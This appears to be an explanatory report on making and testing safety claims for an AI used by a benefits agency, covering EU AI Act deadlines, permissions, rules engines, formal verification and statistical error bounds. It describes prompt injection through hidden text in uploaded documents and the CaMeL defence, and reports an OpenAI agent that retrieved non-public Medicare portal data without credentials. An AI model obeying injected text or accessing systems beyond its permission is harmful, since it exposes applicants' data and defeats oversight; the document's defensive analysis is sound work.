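The EU AI Act also assumes that some error will remain. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, so the list almost certainly covers the benefits agency's system.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. The residual risk, which remains after all safeguards, must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall.

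Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance over the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. This declaration would be unnecessary if the law required perfect accuracy.

Neither article contains a numerical threshold, although some researchers have proposed one. For a benefits system, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an independent body, so the company that sells the AI also decides which errors to count and how many are acceptable. National authorities can challenge its judgment later, but the Act gives them no figure to hold it to. Article 15 doesn't mention confidence levels either. A provider that tested 100 payslips and one that tested 100,000 could both declare 97% accuracy, and an agency comparing their instructions might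 not notice the difference in sample size.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems on the high-risk list, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. The recitals give late technical standards and the slow creation of national frameworks for conformity assessment as the reasons.

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
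| --- | --- |
| On the list of high-risk uses, which includes public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of EU product-safety law, such as AI in some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly from that date on |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

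Under Article 111, as the European Union amended it, the 2030 deadline applies only to public authorities' older systems, and a significant change to a system's design ends the extension early. A benefits system that first goes into service in January 2028 must comply immediately. A private company's old system can stay outside the requirements indefinitely if nobody redesigns it, so the rule for public authorities is stricter in that respect.

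If the benefits agency's AI went into service in 2026 and its design stayed the same, it could handle more than half a million applications between December 2027 and August 2030 before anyone had to declare its accuracy under the Act. An agency that wants the accuracy figure sooner can require it in the purchase contract.

### The Royal Statistical Society's recommendations

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on existing regulators. The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, wants them to ask for more than an accuracy figure. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) makes nine recommendations, and three of them bear directly on safety claims:

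- Every public-sector deployment should come with transparent, statistically grounded evidence of performance, including its limitations.
- Regulators should share a common framework that requires measures of uncertainty, results for subgroups and tests of robustness.
- Anyone deploying AI for high-stakes decisions should check whether the cases it handles resemble its training data, and show how well it performs when they do not.

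The Society gives the current example of live facial recognition, where public claims about accuracy sometimes leave out how the testers chose their sample, how uncertain the result is and how performance differs between demographic groups.

A second paper, the Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (July 2026), makes five recommendations. It calls one-off approval "often a weak form of oversight", because both the models and the people they are used on change. It recommends that organisations test AI where they use it and, before deploying an updated model, use a set method to check that it is as good as the old one. It also recommends giving regulators the power to make firms produce evidence, since a firm has little incentive to run a test that might reveal harm. The other recommendations concern gaps between regulators, regulators' statistical expertise and the guidance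 they give.

Most of this is sensible, and it would fill the gaps in Article 15. However, the March paper goes too far in suggesting that statistical tests can supply "objective thresholds" and that a single score can combine measures of security, accuracy, fairness and explainability. A test can show whether a system wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 eligible people, but not whether that rate is acceptable. A combined score could let good security make up for unfair refusals.

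### When the error falls on a person

The most serious objection to borrowing from auditors is that the mistakes they tolerate mostly involve public money. Millions of taxpayers share the loss when an agency overpays a family by €500, but a family that is wrongly refused benefits bears the whole loss itself. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Mathews*, noted that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, lenders reportedly foreclosed on the family's home and repossessed the furniture, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Paying Eldridge the missed benefits later would not have made up for these hardships.

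Materiality determines what an auditor says about the accounts as a whole, but it does not make an individual error lawful. An overpayment below the threshold is still irregular, and a wrongly refused applicant can still appeal. A stated error rate should likewise describe how the agency performs without excusing individual mistakes. There is a real danger that managers will treat the rate as an allowance and stop looking for mistakes once the agency's errors fall below it.

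The objection is stronger against what auditors choose to count. In 2021 the UK's National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, an average of about £8,900 each. Many of them were widows or married women, and some of the errors went back to 1985. The State Pension was the one large benefit that the auditor had left out of its yearly qualification, because its error rate was so low. The rate was low because the errors were measured against State Pension spending of around £100 billion a year.

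The payment error rate that the US government publishes for SNAP, its food assistance programme, has a different gap: it leaves out wrongful refusals. These go into a separate measure because someone who was refused received no payment to check. The payment error rate was 10.93% in fiscal 2024, covering both overpayments and underpayments but excluding mistakes below that year's threshold of $56. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more will generally have to pay part of the cost of benefits from fiscal 2028. A state could lower its rate by turning away people with complicated incomes, some of whom would be entitled to help.

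Auditing standards already allow public auditors to treat an error as material because of its nature, whatever its size, and wrongly refusing someone money they need to live on is an obvious candidate. The benefits agency could set a much stricter limit for wrongful refusals than for overpayments, measure wrongful refusals by the number of people affected instead of the amount of money, and report them separately for groups such as the self-employed.

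*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people do not judge authority by accuracy alone. They also want to know who made the rules, to get reasons they can follow, and to have a real chance to have a decision reviewed. This is a fair objection to replacing appeals with quality control, which Greenberg accused Mashaw of wanting to do. But the agency can provide reasons and appeals while also counting its errors. To count wrongful refusals, it would have to re-decide the cases of a random sample of refused applicants, including those who never complained.

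## Architectural guarantees: what can be made impossible

An agency can use architectural guarantees to rule out some failures, but it cannot rule out wrongful refusals and so has to count them. A claim that the AI "cannot" cause a failure is justified only if it would still be true after a clever attacker who wants to cause that failure replaced the model. "The AI cannot send a refusal" passes this test at the benefits agency, because the decision software would reject the attacker's refusals too. "The AI cannot invent a deadline" fails it, because the attacker could invent one.

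Most guarantees like this cost something, often in work that goes back to caseworkers.

### Withholding permissions

The simplest guarantee comes from not giving the AI access in the first place. The benefits agency could do this in four steps:

1. List the actions the AI needs for its job, such as reading the documents in one application, recording a recommendation and saving a draft letter.
2. Create an account that can do these things and nothing else.
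3. Make the case database, the payment system and the mail system check that account on every request.
4. Keep all other passwords and access keys out of the model's instructions and files, because a model can use or repeat any key it can read.

If the AI's account can open only the application it is working on, and the AI keeps no notes between cases, it cannot copy another family's medical letter into a draft. It can still put the applicant's own medical details where they don't belong, or overlook a document.

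Letting the AI draft letters but not send them works the same way. The mail system accepts letters only from caseworkers' accounts, so no letter can go out until a caseworker releases it. A wrong letter can still go out if the caseworker doesn't read it properly. If a caseworker could release 50 drafts at once with one button, the guarantee would still formally hold but would be almost worthless.

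All of this depends on the decision software being able to tell the AI from the caseworker. Some AI office assistants work inside an employee's own login. If the agency bought one of those, the AI's refusals would come from a caseworker's account, and the decision software would accept them even though nobody had changed any permissions.

### Approving but never refusing

An agency that wants more automation could let the AI issue awards on its own but send every application it does not approve to a caseworker. No one could then be refused without a human decision. The safeguard covers refusals because a mistaken refusal does the most harm to an individual family.

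Wrong awards remain possible. If the AI approved 120,000 of the 200,000 applications and 1% of those awards were wrong, the agency would make 1,200 wrong awards a year. If the agency later demanded the money back, families who had already spent it would bear the loss. The agency could avoid this by promising not to reclaim an award when the applicant told the truth and the AI made the mistake.

The harder problem is defining a refusal. Awarding €200 to someone entitled to €500 is partly a refusal, and so is closing an application because a document is missing or leaving it in a queue for months. If the AI can do any of these, the agency's promise is much weaker than it sounds. The software should therefore let the AI issue only the full amount that follows from the facts on file, and send every other case to a caseworker, who must decide within a time limit.

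An automatic award is also still a fully automated decision, so a German authority would need a law that permits it.

### A rules engine that calculates entitlement

To check that an award is the full amount, the agency needs something other than the model to calculate that amount. The model can still extract the facts from the documents, and rule-based software (a rules engine) can then calculate the award from those facts.

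*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) gives a reason not to leave this step to a language model. It tests rules with nested exceptions. In a benefits law, such a rule might exclude students unless they have a child, but still exclude those with a child if the other parent is at home and able to provide care. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers repeated the seven questions it failed ten times each, and it was wrong all 70 times. Each failure rejected someone or something that qualified. A more detailed prompt reduced these wrongful rejections to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

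By April most of the seven failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Newer models probably do even better, so the accuracy figures are a weak argument for a rules engine. The stronger argument is that a rules engine changes only when somebody edits it, whereas an agency that tested a rented model in March may have been using a different one in April.

Simpson and colleagues' engine matched the coded rules in all 225 of their scenarios, but they acknowledge that this follows almost automatically from running those rules. Their results on 949 cases from LegalBench, an existing set of legal tests, are more informative. On those cases, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. Their company, Aethis, has an interest in the result because it is deploying the engine in a UK immigration pilot, where solicitors make the decisions.

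The engine cannot detect when its inputs are wrong. Suppose an applicant earns €1,280 a month and the legal limit is €1,500.

| | Income the model extracts | Limit in the engine | Engine's result | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | €1,280 | €1,500 | Award | Award |
| Misread payslip | €1,820 | €1,500 | Refuse | Award |
| Miscoded limit | €1,280 | €1,250 | Refuse | Award |

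The engine compares the two numbers correctly in every row. The agency can promise that nobody will lose a benefit because of an arithmetic error or a failure to apply an exception in the coded rules, and that two people with the same recorded facts will get the same result. It cannot promise that the recorded facts are true. The misread payslip harms one applicant, while the miscoded limit is a correlated failure that can harm many applicants in the same way.

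Adding rules to a model does not necessarily make its results more accurate. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) describes a system for checking offers in regulated procurement, in which a language model finds the facts and predefined rules determine whether the offer is valid. The system performed about as well as the methods it was compared with. Its advantage was that people could see which rule had led to the result. The study used a small set of German-language documents labelled by one person, so it is only a proof of concept.

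### Checking a letter against the law

A similar combination can check the reasons in a letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a checker built for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The checker is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with explicit logical rules.

OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's eligibility manual into logical rules, then translated the explanation in each official notice into the same form. A solver, software that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, compared the explanation and the outcome with the rules. If they conflicted, it listed the provisions involved.

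The test used 50 cases from public hearing records, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The checker assessed each case twice, once as it stood and once with the outcome reversed, so that a notice might say the household's income was too high and then award the benefit. It was right about 98% of the time, and its only errors were in the student cases, where it scored 90%. It was much less reliable at identifying the provision at fault, scoring between 0.51 for income and 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 is perfect.

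These results are little evidence of how well the checker catches ordinary mistakes, because a reversed outcome is an unusually easy contradiction to find. The checker also assesses only the explanation, not the decision, as Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress. In their example, a man in San Diego lost his benefits because his monthly income was $2,678.41. They compare this with a limit of $2,082, which applied to a special category of household, but the county's calculation used the ordinary limit of $1,354. His income exceeded both, so the result was the same. For someone earning $1,700, the choice of limit would have changed the result, and the solver would have used whichever limit it was given.

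At the benefits agency, a check like this could stop letters whose reasons contradict the coded rules, but a letter that applied the right rule to a misread income would pass. The check also could not guarantee that it would catch every contradiction. The solver's logic is exact, but a language model translates each letter for the solver and may misstate what the letter says.

### Separating instructions from untrusted text

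The agency's AI also reads documents written by strangers. An applicant could upload a bank statement containing instructions, in tiny white text, to recommend an award or open someone else's file. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Training a model to ignore such instructions makes the attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tries to rule out part of it by separating the AI's instructions from the text it reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Applied to the benefits agency, the steps would be:

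1. A "privileged" model sees the caseworker's request but none of the applicant's documents. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the documents and returns values such as monthly income. It cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software checks those labels against the agency's policies. One policy might block any payment to an account number that came from an uploaded document.

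Hidden text in a bank statement then cannot add a step to the plan. If the plan doesn't include opening another applicant's file, the AI will not open one, however persuasive the text is.

But the text can still change a value. It might make the quarantined model report an income of zero, and if the plan branches on income, the software would follow the wrong branch. A policy against untrusted values would not solve this, because the agency has to use payslips and every payslip comes from an applicant. The agency could require bank details to come from a verified record, and compare declared income with tax data where the law allows.

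Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out two more gaps. The design treats the user's request as trustworthy, so a caseworker who pasted an applicant's email into the request box would pass its contents to the privileged model. Hidden text can also survive into a summary, where a caseworker might read "identity already confirmed by a supervisor" and believe it.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for testing agents, while its performance on the tasks stayed comparable. How much usefulness it loses depends on the version and the model. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. The designers' revised paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

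Nikolaou and colleagues got a lower figure with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. With no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 cases, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it. A stronger model would probably have fewer of these failures. In another 17 cases, both systems blocked a legitimate request. If the benefits agency had similar results, many applications would go back to caseworkers.

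CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, so the agency's bill for the model could nearly triple.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each used CaMeL. Text that one agent had treated as untrusted reached another as part of its instructions, and the second agent obeyed it. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it. That is a big improvement, but even one success disproves the claim that attacks cannot succeed. Their revised design passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, and no attack in their tests succeeded against it. It made the agents somewhat less useful, though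 the loss was modest for the strongest models.

An agency whose supplier replaces one agent with three should therefore treat the old guarantee as expired.

### Proving that ordinary software is correct

CaMeL's protection depends on the software that runs the plan, and the agency's depends on the software that accepts decisions. Either program could contain a bug. Formal verification can rule out some bugs with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not only the inputs somebody tested.

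For the benefits agency, the specification might be that no refusal can go out unless a caseworker's account has approved it, whatever the sequence of events. A proof would cover events that no tester thought of, such as two requests arriving at the same moment or the server restarting halfway through.

Engineers have formally verified complex software. Tallam and Miller mention CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and CertiKOS, an operating-system kernel. They suggest verifying CaMeL's own software too. The evidence for its safety so far comes mostly from benchmark results.

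The main obstacle has been the labor required. Klein and colleagues' *seL4* (2009) reports that the original proof for the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took around 20 person-years. Few agencies would fund that much work to protect a benefits system.

AI is likely to make these proofs much easier to produce. Language models have become good at writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and proofs about software use the same kind of tools. The agency would not have to trust the model that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a gap in it. The agency could start with the code that decides which accounts may issue a refusal. That code matters far more than the rest and may be only a few hundred lines long.

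Even if proofs were easier to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. If the specification does not treat closing an application as a refusal, even a perfect proof will not rule out refusals made that way. A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the verified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, caused by false assumptions about the unverified parts.

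Nikolaou and colleagues apply a related method to an agent's plan. Their software turns the plan into a map of possible steps, and before the agent acts, a program called a model checker searches the map for any path that breaks a rule. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a computer security team, it caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to check.

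Plan checking is useful because permissions can only forbid actions. A permission can stop the AI from refusing an applicant, but it cannot ensure that anyone deals with her application. A plan checker can enforce a rule such as "every application marked unreadable must reach a caseworker". However, it may block some safe plans because it treats uncertain cases as unsafe, and it still relies on the model to recognise that a document is unreadable.

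### Why the same proofs do not work for language models

In principle, formal verification also works on neural networks, by proving that for every input in some range, the output has a stated property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

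Each of those networks had 300 artificial neurons, each either active or inactive, which gives 2<sup>300</sup> possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification methods can skip most of these combinations, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem belongs to a class for which no known method stays fast as the network grows. Later tools handle larger networks, but mainly for narrow properties, such as whether an image keeps its classification after tiny changes. Large language models are far larger than the 300-neuron networks, with billions of learned numbers.

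The other difficulty is writing the specification, and faster computers would not remove it. "The other aircraft is close and on the left" translates easily into numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what counts as a photograph of a payslip, or as a sentence that misstates the law. The agency might be able to prove that slightly brightening a particular photograph never changes the income the model reads from it. But if the model misreads the original, the proof would only show that it misreads the brighter versions in the same way.

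Narrow properties can still be worth proving for small predictive models. An agency that uses such a model to choose applications for a fraud check could require proof that reporting a disability never raises an applicant's score when everything else stays the same. The agency could publish that as a categorical claim about the model itself. The proof would not show that the scores are accurate, or that the model doesn't pick up disability through other information, such as medical expenses.

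### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved non-public data without an account or password. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Shortly before, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian government body.

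SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's statement in September that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. People disagreed about whether the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the website's archived code pointed visitors to a part of the system that required no login. The documents released in November suggest that the agent did more than follow a link, and Services Australia's staff confirmed a vulnerability. On either account, the barrier between public and non-public files did not work as intended.

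Before June, an official could have said in good faith that the public cannot read the portal's internal files. The rule was sensible, but the system did not enforce it. The benefits agency's claim about refusals could fail in the same way because of a forgotten test account, an old interface left switched on, or a supplier's maintenance login. Limiting the agency's own AI would not stop somebody else's agent. An agent that keeps trying different routes may find a gap that ordinary visitors never would.

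Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI in September, almost three months later. Agencies tend to monitor for the errors they expect, so a failure that everyone believes impossible can easily go unnoticed. The benefits agency should retest its permissions after every change to the system and search its records every night for refusals that no caseworker decided, even though the search should always come back empty.

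## Error-rate bounds: what testing can prove

If no permission or rules engine can rule out a mistake, the agency has to test for it. It can then report an error-rate bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence level. The calculation is short and requires no knowledge of how the AI works.

### A run of clean tests

Suppose the benefits agency picks draft letters at random and lawyers check whether each one misstates the law. If the AI gets a fraction p of all its letters wrong, a random letter is correct with probability 1 − p, and n random letters are all correct with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

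The lawyers check 3,000 letters and find no mistakes. Some error rates would make that result very surprising:

| True error rate | Chance that 3,000 random letters are all correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.03% | 41% |

For 95% confidence, statisticians rule out every error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is very close to 3/n unless n is small. For 3,000 letters, the bound is 0.1%, or 200 of the agency's 200,000 letters a year.

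The clean test therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 letters misstates the law. The true number of wrong letters could be 200 a year, 20, or none. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so the same claim would need about 4,600 clean letters.

A system with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of handling a test sample of 3,000 letters without an error. A provider that tests in private can exploit this by testing ten separate samples of that size, which gives it about a 40% chance of at least one error-free result to show the agency. The purchase contract should make the provider announce each test beforehand and report every result.

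### When the tests find mistakes

If the lawyers find mistakes, the bound is the rate at which they would have had only a 5% chance of finding so few.

| Mistakes in 3,000 letters | Rate in the sample | 95% upper bound | Wrong letters a year at the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 320 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 420 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 700 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 1,130 |

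If an agency found five mistakes in its sample and reported only the sample's error rate, it would tell the public to expect about 330 wrong letters a year, although the evidence is also compatible with 700.

A test that allows no mistakes can fail a system that meets the target. A system that gets 1 in 3,000 letters wrong has a third of the target error rate of 1 in 1,000, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 letters without a mistake. A longer test is fairer. If the agency checks about 10,500 letters and allows up to five mistakes, a pass supports the same claim, and this system would pass about 86% of the time. The agency has to fix the length of the test in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good would make the bound too low.

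### Small groups

A random sample contains few people from small groups. Suppose 2% of the agency's applicants, or 4,000 a year, are full-time carers. About 60 of the 3,000 sampled letters will be theirs. Even if all 60 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for carers is nearly 5%, or almost 200 wrong letters in a group of 4,000. The agency could truthfully publish a bound of 0.1% for all applicants while knowing very little about the error rate for carers.

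To get a bound of 0.1% for carers alone, the lawyers would have to check about 3,000 carers' letters. Ten groups would require 30,000 letters. An agency that cannot check that many could accept a weaker bound for small groups, as long as it publishes that bound next to the overall one.

### One in a million

Some mistakes are so harmful that 1 in 1,000 would be far too many. For example, the AI might put a woman's new address in a letter to the violent partner she left. To show that this happens in at most one letter in a million, the agency would need about 3 million test letters without this error, which is 15 years of applications. At ten minutes a letter, one lawyer would need about 300 years to read them. The agency would do better to keep protected addresses out of the AI's reach, because an architectural guarantee doesn't depend on measuring how often a rare error occurs.

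Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

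The wait is much shorter for systems that receive inputs rarely in normal use but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months. The benefits agency's AI seems to be such a system, because a computer could produce years' worth of draft letters fairly quickly. But testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and a lawyer would need more than a tenth of a second to do that.

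Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how failure rates would fall as developers fixed bugs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers removed the first bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Nobody could check whether the trend continued that far.

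Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another t hours without one at t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 1,000 more is therefore only even. By the same reasoning, if the agency sent 3,000 letters, less than a week's output, without a mistake, there would still be roughly an even chance of a mistake in the next 3,000.

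Other evidence, such as the developer's record, can make an observer more confident, but records are usually short. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a developer that has met its target in ten projects out of ten still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing it in the next. They attribute the limit to a shortage of evidence, which better statistical methods would not fix. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends probabilistic testing, describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

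Ordinary error rates are still worth measuring. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set any fixed numerical limit. How much testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000 letters takes about 500 hours of a lawyer's time, which a large agency can afford.

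### Adding a second model

An agency could have a second AI model check the first. If each misreads 1 in 1,000 payslips and their mistakes are independent, both will misread the same payslip only about once in a million payslips. A few thousand tests would then seem to show a one-in-a-million error rate, but that figure depends on the assumption that the mistakes are independent.

Engineers had the same hope for critical software. They planned to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that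 makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

A blurred payslip is hard for any model. If the first model misreads 1,000 payslips in a million and the second misreads 30% of those, both will be wrong on 300. The second model is still useful, but the agency can measure that 30% only by testing both models on the same payslips, and it needs as many tests for a rare joint failure as for any other equally rare failure.

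### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

The agency can also choose an acceptable error rate first and adjust the system to meet it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for doing this when a system has a setting that makes it more or less cautious.

Suppose the AI gives a confidence score to every income it reads from a payslip. If the score reaches a threshold, the income goes straight into the file, and otherwise a caseworker reads the payslip. The agency wants the AI to put a wrong income into the file for at most 1% of payslips. It would proceed as follows:

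1. Collect 1,999 payslips for which it knows the true income. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong incomes that would have gone straight into the file.
3. Add one to the count, as if the next payslip were certain to go wrong, and divide by 2,000.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than 1%, and stays there for every higher threshold.

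With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Incomes entered automatically | Wrong incomes among them | (Wrong + 1) / 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1,800 | 41 | 2.1% |
| 0.90 | 1,600 | 27 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 1,400 | 19 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 900 | 4 | 0.25% |

The agency would choose 0.95 and send about 30% of payslips to caseworkers. The method works for any model, but it has three conditions. The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having the same joint probabilities in any order. A stricter setting must never increase the error being counted. The strictest setting must meet the target, which it does here because the AI enters no incomes if caseworkers read every payslip.

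Exchangeability explains why adding one is enough. The new payslip is equally likely to be any of the 2,000, so its chance of being wrong is the number of wrong payslips divided by 2,000. The agency doesn't know whether the new payslip will be wrong, so it counts that payslip as wrong, which adds one to the number.

The guarantee is an average over both the new cases and the calibration cases the agency happened to collect, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit, so an unlucky set of calibration cases can produce a threshold that is too lax. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on software that outlines polyps in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp area. They randomly split their images 1,000 times, using 1,000 images for calibration each time. On average the software missed 9.87%, with a standard deviation of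 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% in many splits.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than an error-rate bound, but it needs fewer cases. For a target of 0.1%, it needs at least 999 calibration cases, with no errors at the chosen threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no errors. An agency that wants to publish a figure for the specific system it runs should set the threshold with one set of cases and calculate an error-rate bound from a fresh set.

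Like any overall error rate, the guarantee does not limit the risk of error for a single applicant or a particular group. The 1% limit is a share of all payslips, so the error rate among automatic entries alone can exceed 1%. In the table, 19 of the 1,400 automatic entries are wrong, or about 1.4%.

The agency could not simply switch to controlling that 1.4%, because a stricter threshold might remove mostly correct entries and so raise the share that are wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the original method can miss its target by a wide margin when the error rate can rise in this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such error rates, provided that adding or removing one case has little effect on the risk of the chosen setting.

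For letters, the closest existing work is probably *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI summaries of medical documents. It uses conformal risk control to limit hallucinations (statements the AI made up). It uses a different statistical procedure for omissions because it has to choose two settings at once. The agency's letters could also need separate limits for invented rules and missing deadlines.

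### Levy and Perl's certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to certify AI systems against a stated failure rate. Their proposal has two stages:

1. A public authority fixes the failure probability it will tolerate and the input domain, meaning the range of variation in the inputs that the system must cope with.
2. The developer uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate whether the system's failure rate is within the limit.

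The first stage would supply the number that the EU AI Act leaves out. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which also reflects a decision about how many accidents to accept. The authority would have to make that decision in public before the test, and anyone could repeat the test later. A significant update to the system would require a new certificate.

The second stage has more problems. Levy and Katz (2021) designed *RoMA* for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. RoMA starts with an input that the classifier labels correctly, such as a photograph of a cat, and makes about 1,000 slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the classifier gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong label would score above a set limit. In one example, the scores averaged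 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059, and the limit was 0.6, so the estimated chance of staying below the limit was about 96%.

gRoMA repeats this for many inputs with the same label and averages the results. It skips any input that the classifier gets wrong before anyone alters it. In the test by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, the classifier had an accuracy of 93.7%, so it mislabelled more than 6% of the test images. Its robustness scores were nevertheless between 99.52% and 99.91%.

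The tools therefore measure whether correct answers are stable, and an authority that read the scores as accuracy would be badly misled. If the benefits agency's AI always mistook an annual bonus for monthly income, the test would exclude those payslips and the score would not change.

RoMA also assumes that alterations happen by chance, like scratches on a camera lens, and Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attackers. This is a serious gap for a benefits agency because some applicants have a reason to alter their documents. An attacker can search for the one alteration in a billion that works, which random testing would almost certainly miss.

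RoMA also relies on the scores following a bell curve. In Levy and Katz's experiments, they did so for fewer than 13% of the test images. A mathematical transformation often fixed this, but RoMA still gave no result for 18% of its runs in one experiment and about 10% in another. Even when the curve seems to fit, it is weak evidence about very rare failures. The highest of 1,000 scores on a bell curve is usually a little over three standard deviations above the average, whereas a one-in-a-billion score is about six above. RoMA has no data that far out, so its estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape there.

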